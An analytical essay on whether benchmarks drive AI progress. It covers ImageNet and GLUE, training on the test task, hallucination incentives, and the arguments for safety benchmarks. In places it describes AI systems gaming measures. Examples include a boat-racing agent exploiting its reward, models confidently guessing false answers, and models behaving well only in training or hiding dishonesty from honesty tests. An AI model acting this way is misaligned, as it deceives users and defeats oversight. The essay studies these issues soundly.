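The first row covers the main years of the challenge, when better methods account for nearly two thirds of the gain. The other rows extend to later models trained on much larger collections of images, where compute and data matter more. Solving ImageNet therefore took better methods as well as more compute, and the contest gave people a way to compare candidate methods.

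Most of the improvements in method worked by using compute more efficiently. Improvements of this kind account for about 60 of the 65 percent in the step from AlexNet to ResNet50. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also discuss an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who reran 15 published models and found that newer designs could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, equivalent to a halving every 16 months. The halving time depends heavily on the chosen accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations range from almost eight months for 60 percent accuracy to less than one month for 88 percent.

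The division is approximate. Few papers reported their compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated most of it from each network's design and training time. The year term also includes the effect of any other improvement over time, such as in researchers' skill at tuning. Because the analysis uses AlexNet as its baseline, it explains little about why AlexNet beat its rivals.

An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu also describe, gives more direct evidence that methods contribute to progress. Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by more than half without using more data or compute.

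### New test images for old programs

By 2018 researchers had been comparing programs on the same ImageNet images for years, often tuning them on images whose labels were public. Some of the apparent progress could have been adaptation to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and giving paid workers the same instructions.

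Every program did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top-1 accuracy of the best one fell from 83 to 72 percent. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the challenge. But the order of the programs hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A program that scores 60 percent on the old images would score about 46 percent on the new ones, and one that scores 80 percent would score about 69 percent. The gap between them would grow from 20 points to about 22.

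That slope is the main evidence against overfitting to the test. Later programs followed more rounds of tuning on the old images. If tuning had produced their advantage, that advantage should have shrunk on new images, but it grew slightly. Chance can't explain the general drop in accuracy either, because with 10,000 images chance would account for a point or two at most. Recht and colleagues think their images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so a small change in how people select images can shift the score by more than ten points.

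The new test set still resembled the old one. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each. They excluded every ImageNet category. They used a language model to choose images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures, by comparing the captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels. A program trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97 percent of the time.

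Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine network designs, from AlexNet to designs published after the challenge ended, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. To avoid unintentionally favouring the order they expected, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative gains. Accuracy ranged from 57 percent for AlexNet to 85 percent for the best design on ImageNet, and from about 40 to 60 percent on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across all nine designs, accuracies relative to AlexNet's on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

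This is strong evidence that the major advances were not specific to ImageNet, but weaker evidence that rankings always transfer, because the nine landmark designs differ widely in quality and their order is easier to reproduce than that of close competitors. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, also trained from scratch on each dataset. Designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do well on a dataset of insects but badly on one of power lines. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, older datasets.

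### Hardt's account of why benchmarks worked

In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *ImageNot*, concludes from these experiments that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, whereas absolute scores don't replicate even between similar datasets. ImageNet therefore worked well as what Koyejo calls a compass, but poorly as a certificate of how accurate a model would be on other data.

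Hardt also argues that nobody had a sound theory of why benchmarks should work. The standard statistical advice was to lock test data in a vault, but researchers put it on the internet and reused it repeatedly. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt writes. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) also presents the critics' case, including the charge that benchmarks reward gaming and narrow what researchers pursue. Hardt accepts these criticisms but argues that anyone who thinks AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked.

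Benchmarks were in use throughout this progress, but chips were also getting cheaper, so the timing alone doesn't show that benchmarks caused it. The replication studies show that ImageNet measured relative progress well, but they don't show that it caused the progress.

In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the benchmarks group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports a later proof that noisy labels need not prevent reliable rankings. When annotators are unreliable, collecting one label per image is the best policy. ImageNet's builders may therefore have taken more care over labels than a ranking required. Clean labels still had value for training, since networks trained on ImageNet adapted better to a further task than networks trained on ImageNot.

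A benchmark that ranks models well may also fail to match its purpose. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used studies with human participants to show that ImageNet's collection process had introduced biases that leading models exploit. According to Salaudeen and Hardt's summary, gains on ImageNet still carried over to general object recognition, but the biases made real improvements harder to identify.

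### What might have happened without ImageNet

Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet, so all the evidence on this question is indirect. The best evidence concerns whether another large dataset could have taken ImageNet's place. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that one could, since researchers who tested the same designs on ImageNot, a different large dataset, would have recognized the same advances. But their comparison ranks designs that already existed, so it does not show that anybody would have invented them without ImageNet.

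*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method that does well on the fashionable benchmark attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve it further, and that the community then mistakes this head start for inherent superiority. The nine designs in the ImageNot experiment had all been through this process. They could not include a family of methods that researchers abandoned in 2013, so the experiment cannot rule out that a different benchmark would have favoured a different family.

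It is harder to judge what would have happened without a large shared test. A smaller test, CIFAR-10, already existed and had 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. Hardt writes that its rankings largely agree with ImageNet's, and that some of the best ImageNet designs are said to have begun there, so CIFAR-10 might have guided later research fairly well.

CIFAR-10 would have made a less dramatic case for neural networks. In tests by Recht and colleagues, an early convolutional network got 88.5 percent of images right, against 85.6 percent for a strong older method. The network's error rate was about a fifth lower, roughly half of AlexNet's relative lead in 2012. The comparison is loose, because Recht and colleagues wrote their own version of the older method. Still, it suggests that ImageNet's scale made the advantage of neural networks more visible.

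Graphics processors would have kept improving without ImageNet, and researchers had discussed deep networks for decades, so somebody would probably have combined the two before long. If so, ImageNet brought the rise of deep learning forward, but no study establishes whether it did so by one year or by ten.

### The benchmarks that nobody used

Arguments from ImageNet rely on a benchmark that succeeded, while other image collections of comparable scale from the same period never became the standard test. TinyImages held 80 million pictures, but nobody had checked the labels by hand. The LotusHill dataset offered detailed annotations of more than 600,000 images and video frames, but was not free.

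The best available counts of dataset use come from a study by Bernard Koch, who co-wrote the history of AI benchmarking with Peterson, and three colleagues. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch says they examined about 130 research communities, each devoted to one task, and tens of thousands of papers. Many communities concentrated on a few datasets, and this concentration had increased since 2015. Of roughly 400 institutions that had created datasets, about 12 accounted for at least half of all use, mostly through one or two datasets each. Researchers kept creating new datasets that others did not adopt.

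A new benchmark's success depends on who publishes it and when, as well as on its quality. Koch points out that researchers may choose a well-known dataset over a more suitable one because reviewers will recognize it. Good datasets can also cost millions of dollars, which favours rich institutions.

These figures weaken the inference from ImageNet to benchmarks in general, but they don't provide a failure rate. Koch's group used Papers with Code, a public catalogue of papers and datasets that may omit benchmarks nobody adopted. Low use also doesn't always mean that a benchmark is flawed. For example, its task may interest few people.

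## Language benchmarks and large-scale pretraining, 2018–2026

GLUE, a collection of nine tests of English sentence understanding released in April 2018, was the closest counterpart to ImageNet in language research. Researchers were then adopting a new way to build language models, in which they trained a model to predict words in a large body of ordinary text (pretraining), then adjusted it to each task with labelled examples (fine-tuning). Pretrained models passed the human baseline on GLUE after 15 months and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, after about 19. Because the benchmarks and the method spread together, we can't tell from timing alone which drove the other.

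### What GLUE and SuperGLUE contain

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from existing datasets. Two of its nine tasks ask whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a line from a film review expresses approval. Three ask how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The other four are inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The largest training set has 393,000 examples and the smallest 634. The designers included small sets on purpose, because they expected that separate models trained from scratch for each task would do poorly on them.

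Entrants upload their answers to a website, which computes the overall score

S = (1/T) Σₜ (1/mₜ) Σⱼ sₜⱼ,

where T is the number of tasks, mₜ the number of metrics for task t, and sₜⱼ the system's result on metric j of that task. Every task has the same weight, so the 146 test items of GLUE's smallest task count for as much as the 391,000 of its largest.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept two of GLUE's hardest tasks, added six and used the same kind of average. The table compares its human baseline with the score of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents the system as the first single model to pass the human average.

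| Task | What the system must do | Test items | Human | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 3,245 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Decide whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open | 250 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer about a paragraph true or false | 1,800 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
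| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name, using a news article | 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 300 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 1,400 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | | 89.8 | 89.9 |

People did better than DeBERTa on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. DeBERTa's narrow overall lead depends on MultiRC. Half of that task's score is the share of questions for which every proposed answer is judged correctly, and people did this for only 51.9 percent of questions. Without MultiRC, people would lead by 1.2 points. Even with it, DeBERTa's lead is equivalent to about one more correct answer on WSC, which has 146 items, each worth almost 0.09 points of the overall average.

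### Scores from release to the human baseline

The table gives the main scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and models.

| Date | System | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline at GLUE's release | 70.0 | |
| By October 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | 72.8 | |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | 80.5 | |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training, at SuperGLUE's release | | 71.5 |
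| 24 May 2019 | Best system to date | 83.9 | |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google) | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | | 89.9 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | | 90.3 |
| | Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Nangia and Bowman established GLUE's human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) by testing non-experts who had received brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. They called the result a conservative estimate. A system that passed it had beaten newcomers to the task, who had seen far fewer examples than the system had.

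### Whether the benchmarks drove the advance

The case against the benchmarks starts with the pretraining objective. A next-word model such as GPT learns by maximizing

Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word xᵢ after the words before it. BERT, the work of Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, learns mainly by filling in gaps. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. In both cases the text itself supplies the right answers, and no benchmark enters the calculation. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that next-word prediction freed training data from human annotation, so companies could use almost any text they found online.

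Larger models with the same kind of pretraining also scored higher. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the 2019 paper on T5, reports GLUE averages for five sizes of the model. They rise steadily from 77.4 for the smallest to 90.3 for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. SuperGLUE's designers attributed the progress on GLUE to larger models, more compute, more data and better network designs.

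SuperGLUE's designers received about 30 task proposals in 2019. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that they had to reject the large majority because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human annotators. The SuperGLUE paper also mentions licensing problems and awkward formats. BERT predates the call for proposals, so a place in SuperGLUE can't have caused its success on the rejected tasks.

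A benchmark can also fail to show progress in pretraining. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares benchmark accuracy with pretraining loss, the average penalty for poor word predictions. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stays near the 25 percent expected from random guessing until the loss falls below about 2.2. Until then, developers who watched only MMLU would have seen no improvement from additional compute, even though the loss was falling.

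The strongest argument for the benchmarks is that they helped researchers choose among many ways to pretrain a model. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT a second training task, judging whether one sentence followed another in a document. They chose it because question answering and inference depend on how sentences relate, and GLUE tests both. BERT then scored 7.7 points higher than GPT on GLUE, a scale that other researchers already used. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes such benchmarks but states that researchers first effectively demonstrated BERT's success on GLUE.

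Benchmarks have since influenced pretraining more directly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the developers of the Gemma and Llama 3 model families chose their mixtures of pretraining text by comparing benchmark results. The training objective itself was still word prediction.

It is easier to show that benchmarks affected these choices than to show that the choices mattered much. DeBERTa, for example, passed SuperGLUE's human baseline after pretraining on masked-word prediction, without BERT's sentence-order task. It had 1.5 billion parameters against T5's 11 billion, so design mattered as well as size. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that benchmark-driven research is good at finding what works but can confuse the effects of scale, data and compute, because several often change at once.

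Most likely, word prediction produced the models' abilities, while GLUE and SuperGLUE helped researchers compare training recipes and persuaded others to adopt the better ones. No study measures how much slower adoption would have been without these benchmarks. This interpretation supports the attention premise more than the solution premise, because language research already had a training objective that improved performance on many tasks at once, and a new safety benchmark doesn't provide an equivalent one for safety.

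### What the scores measured

Samuel Bowman, who helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, criticized such benchmarks in his paper with Dahl. They observe that systems at the top of the leaderboards could fail badly on simple tests of the skills the benchmarks were meant to cover. In 2019, the best system had passed the human average on GLUE's main tasks. But on GLUE's diagnostic set, which tests specific features such as double negation, models reached an agreement score of 0.42 and people 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

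Bowman and Dahl propose four requirements for a language benchmark:

1. A higher score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task.
2. The test labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
4. The benchmark should discourage harmful social bias.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

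Disagreement among annotators helps explain some "superhuman" scores. Suppose annotators disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". A person answers according to their own reading, whereas a model can learn from the training set which answer annotators usually give. The model may then beat any single person at predicting the majority label without understanding the sentences better.

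Benchmarks need more test items to detect progress as systems improve. Raising accuracy from 80 to 81 percent removes a twentieth of the errors, as does raising it from 98 to 98.1 percent. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the first improvement takes a few thousand test items, and that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. Several SuperGLUE tasks have only a few hundred test items.

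Raji and colleagues dispute that such benchmarks measure general ability. They argue that if GLUE tested general language understanding, its tasks should follow from some theory of what understanding involves, and they call the tasks "samples of convenience". The selection process they criticize was actually SuperGLUE's. Its designers took proposals from colleagues and filtered them by licence, format and difficulty. The resulting benchmark covers only English and mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world.

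Raji and colleagues also quote He and colleagues, who called DeBERTa's result "an important milestone toward general AI". The same passage, however, says that the model had by no means reached human-level language understanding. Raji and colleagues worry that such scores appear in marketing without the qualification and are then taken as evidence that a product will work in practice.

The two critiques lead to different remedies. Bowman and Dahl want larger, better-annotated benchmarks, and they reject the popular shortcut of keeping only questions that an existing model gets wrong. A new model could do well on such a test just by making different mistakes, because the test omits the questions the existing model got right. Raji and colleagues think no fixed dataset, however large, can capture general understanding. They would keep benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks and study broader abilities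 with audits, error analysis and other methods. Both critiques allow benchmarks to serve as compasses, in Koyejo's term, but not to certify general understanding.

### Practice on the test task

A model can improve on a benchmark by becoming more capable or by getting more practice at that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the second "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because the model doesn't have to see the actual test items. For example, developers might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data because they know the model will have to answer questions both from users and on benchmarks.

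To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. They compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, using the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the point at which scores rise above chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

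The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same training data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models outscored the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared once all of them had equal practice. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but they did when the same answers were listed as multiple-choice options. Practice with the multiple-choice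 format can explain that change more easily than memorized test items can.

Giving models equal practice on the task also revealed abilities in much smaller models. This qualifies the finding that MMLU scores stay at chance until pretraining loss is low, because some of the apparent delay came from unfamiliarity with the task. Developers could have used MMLU as a guide earlier if they had given small models suitable practice.

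*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) extends the comparison to models fine-tuned for reasoning. These models led their base models by about 27 points on average, but most of the lead disappeared once the base models had comparable practice. Some models kept a consistent advantage, including versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which were trained on a stronger model's answers.

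These results make comparisons between language models less reliable, and Hardt notes that rankings on benchmarks with many tasks are also less stable than ImageNet's were. But the results are also some of the clearest evidence that benchmarks affect what developers do. Developers trained their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and the models improved partly by getting better at taking the test.

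### FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

Scores on much harder tests have since risen as quickly as they did on GLUE. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

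The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath.

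| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 months |

These results are good evidence for part of the solution premise, because general-purpose models made rapid progress on two very different kinds of problems that had looked far too hard for them. GPT-6 Astra's two scores also show that a saturated benchmark may reveal little about performance elsewhere.

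The speed of the rise is much weaker evidence of its cause. Companies would want models that can do paid work or hard mathematics even if nobody published a score for either, and a general improvement in models would raise both scores whether or not developers looked at them. Speed also depends on how difficult designers make the test. SuperGLUE's designers, for instance, removed tasks that were too easy for existing models or too hard for people without extensive training. A test that is slightly too hard for current models will saturate sooner than a harder one, even if both attract the same effort. Comparing these results with those on similar tasks that had no public benchmark, after giving every model equal practice, would provide better evidence of cause.

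### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Benchmarks can also encourage unwanted behaviour. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

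Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

- guessing: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p
- abstaining: 0.

Guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random birthday.

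Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, so a leaderboard would rank it first even though it made 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

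They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With an 80 percent chance the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. In the example of 100 questions, the cautious model would keep its 60 points, while the guessing model would fall from 70 to −20.

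Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, where a model can't learn a reliable pattern for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but it would then lose points on most major benchmarks, which explains why hallucinations persist.

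"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that guessing is the best policy when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and shows that such scoring is common. This analysis of incentives is evidence that benchmarks influence how models behave. The paper doesn't train otherwise identical models under this scoring and under scoring that penalizes wrong guesses, then compare how often each hallucinates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

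Their argument also bears on the uptake premise. Benchmarks for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that these benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". One extra test can fix a minor habit, such as beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because fixing it doesn't lower scores on other tests, but a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and doubt that another hallucination benchmark would be enough.

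## Safety researchers take up the argument, 2016–2026

Safety researchers began turning their concerns into standard experiments in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five kinds of accident and suggested tests for each. One kind was harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to finish sooner. In 2017 DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight small grid environments. In several of them, the agent learns from a visible reward, but researchers score it on a hidden measure of what they wanted, so it scores lower when the reward leads it to do something else. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) had simulated robots reach goals without hitting obstacles, and recorded safety violations separately from the reward.

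These environments suited agents that learn by trial and error. Language models soon drew more attention, and from 2021 researchers proposed safety tests for them and gave reasons to expect the rest of the field to take part.

### A score for existing models

In 2021 Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation organization METR, proposed measuring how often a language model obviously does worse at a task than it could. She called a model misaligned if it produces output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when users want A and when they want B. Researchers could show that a model can produce A by getting it to do so with a suitable prompt or after fine-tuning on a little extra data, or by finding that it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

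If a model repeats a popular misconception but answers correctly when the question is reworded, Barnes would count the first answer as misaligned. A wrong answer to a long sum would not have counted as misaligned in 2021, because models could not yet do much mental arithmetic. This separates alignment from capability, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, because the same wrong answer can count against a newer model that has learned arithmetic.

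Human contractors would sort outputs into clearly misaligned, clearly aligned and ambiguous, and researchers would refine the instructions until few ambiguous cases remained. The goal was to support statements such as "less than 2 percent of outputs are obviously misaligned". To address overfitting, Barnes proposed drawing the test prompts from real use. A company that tuned its model to those prompts would do little harm, because the model would then behave well on the requests it receives.

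Barnes cautioned that a good score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous misalignment in later systems, and that the score probably wouldn't reveal deception. Barnes expected it to be useful mainly for pressing companies to apply known alignment methods to their products.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a broader programme in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which covered robustness to attacks and rare events, monitoring for misuse and hidden faults, alignment, and the use of machine learning against outside dangers such as cyberattacks. They asked for benchmarks built around extreme events that cause large drops in accuracy, and for contests in which some researchers plant backdoors (faults that only a secret trigger sets off) and others try to find them.

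In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that optimizers exploit imperfect measures. In one boat-racing game, a trained agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They also did not trust competition to make companies careful. They cited Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with a rival; two crashes then killed 346 people. They hoped that early research would make safety cheaper, and that regulators could demand more once ready-made solutions existed. This version of the uptake premise doesn't require companies to compete on a safety score.

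### The strategy of 2022

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside, its first employee, proposed using benchmarks to draw more machine-learning researchers into safety work. Hendrycks had already helped create MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. By his count, about 2 percent of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, concerned safety, and the two thought the share should exceed 30 percent. Many researchers then considered talk of human-level AI disreputable. A benchmark could give them a concrete safety problem to work on, whether or not they took concerns about human-level AI seriously.

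Hendrycks and Woodside started from the claim that metrics drive progress in machine learning. They argued that a metric reduces a vague problem to a manageable one and lets researchers compare different methods on the same scale. It also makes small improvements visible, and these can accumulate. They therefore held that the first step in any new area is to define a good metric.

They also argued that datasets outlast methods. New techniques periodically replace old ones, as AlexNet did in vision and BERT in language. Somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still applied in 2022, but could have built a dataset that was still in use, or recruited researchers who later trained others. This is a reason to build benchmarks before anyone knows what kind of AI system will matter.

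They thought mathematical theory had guided deep learning poorly. Computer vision researchers of the 1980s treated their subject as applied mathematics, centred on geometry and optimization, and did not solve it. Even when a technique works, researchers often can't explain why. One example is the residual connection, which lets a signal skip some of a network's layers. If nobody can predict which ideas will help, researchers have to try many and need a quick way to recognize the few that work.

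Finally, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that researchers should study "microcosms", small problems that faithfully represent large ones. They compared these to a wind tunnel for testing a racing bicycle. ImageNet was a good microcosm because methods that did well on it also helped with other visual tasks, and some even helped with speech and text. They thought some gridworlds were too simplified to be useful as microcosms.

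The historical evidence fits parts of this case better than others. ImageNet outlasted the hand-designed features used by its first winners. In language, methods have tended to outlast benchmarks. Models passed the human baselines of GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years, while pretraining remained the standard method. A safety dataset might also age quickly, particularly if it lists faults that the next generation of models doesn't have.

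Object detection had well-established benchmarks, but Hendrycks and Woodside report in their own survey of progress that scores barely improved between 2017 and 2021. They also put video understanding about ten years behind image understanding. These cases are reasons not to expect a good metric to produce rapid progress on its own, though they don't refute the claim that metrics help.

### The objection that safety needs more than metrics

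One reader objected that the strategy reduces AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behaviour, and that attracting attention doesn't guarantee progress or even more hours of work. The reader also wanted a theory of why techniques such as residual connections work, so that people could identify dangers that no benchmark covers.

Woodside and the reader disagreed about what the failures of theory in deep learning imply for safety. Woodside thought they made theory unlikely to succeed for safety, although a usable theory would give stronger assurance than trial and error. The reader argued that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, that researchers abandoned it because automated learning produced more capable systems, and that safety might require accepting less capable systems that people understand better. The reader also pointed out that researchers had used theory to predict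 some failures of machine-learning systems before observing them.

Part of the objection has an answer. Hendrycks and Woodside called a metric the first step, which leaves room for other kinds of work. Researchers can also use theory to decide what to measure. Safety researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that a model might behave well only during training, and others later built test models that did this. But a benchmark can include only failures that somebody has thought of, and better scores are little evidence about the rest. The comparison with ImageNet doesn't help here, because an unforeseen kind of photograph rarely did much damage.

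### Incentives and regulation

Isabella Duan, who works on AI governance, argued that a safety benchmark could start a "race to the top", because reviewers expect new papers to report results on accepted benchmarks, and funders and laboratories direct resources towards those benchmarks. Duan thought this would matter especially in China, where researchers might be more willing to join a scientific competition than to adopt standards written by Western companies.

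Duan's best precedent is a safety contest that an employers' association in Finland ran among construction firms. More than 70 percent of sites took part, and an evaluation estimated that the contest prevented about 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. This suggests that firms will compete on safety if somebody compares them publicly. However, the contest was harder to game than a fixed set of questions, because inspectors visited working building sites without notice.

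Benchmarks could also help regulators. An auditor without numbers must rely on judgement, and may be incompetent, have a conflict of interest or go easy on clients to win business. A benchmark lets others check the auditor's conclusion. Competition on the benchmark also shows what level of safety is achievable, so governments are less likely to set a standard that is too low or impossible to meet.

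Duan did not expect companies to supply good benchmarks on their own. A company that cares only about prestige and revenue would prefer a weak benchmark or none, since a good one would force it to spend more on safety. Companies with mixed motives might still avoid a test that makes their models look bad. Duan therefore wanted academic or independent institutions to build the tests, and thought governments lacked the technical skill to do so.

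Duan also qualified the attention premise. A new benchmark has the most effect when researchers already think a problem is important but have only anecdotes about it, and a benchmark alone won't persuade them to care about a problem. SafeLife, an environment for testing whether agents avoid side effects, drew few submissions and had little influence.

Duan thought bad benchmarks were a risk worth taking, because critics can expose them more easily than vague "best practices". That argument is weaker for tests of deception. Duan acknowledged that a crude honesty test might select for both honest models and models that hide their dishonesty well. Users could then trust a dangerous model more than if there had been no test.

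### Rules for designing a benchmark

Hendrycks and Woodside give advice on designing benchmarks in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*. Most of the advice is about how to get researchers to adopt a benchmark.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Include at least a few thousand test items | Researchers can then detect a 1 percent improvement |
| Show a clear floor and ceiling, with random and human scores where possible | Researchers avoid a test that may already be at its limit |
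| Summarize the result in one number | People remember it and are more likely to report it |
| Design the test so that it needs no updates | Scores stay comparable over time |
| Start where current models score low | A score of 90 percent suggests that little remains to be done |
| Do without human graders | They cost money, and universities must get ethics approval |
| Avoid combining several fields, and supply clean software | Few researchers know language, vision and robotics equally well |
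| Show that a new method beats a simple baseline | This demonstrates that progress is possible |
| Draw on many sources of variation | The score becomes harder to game |

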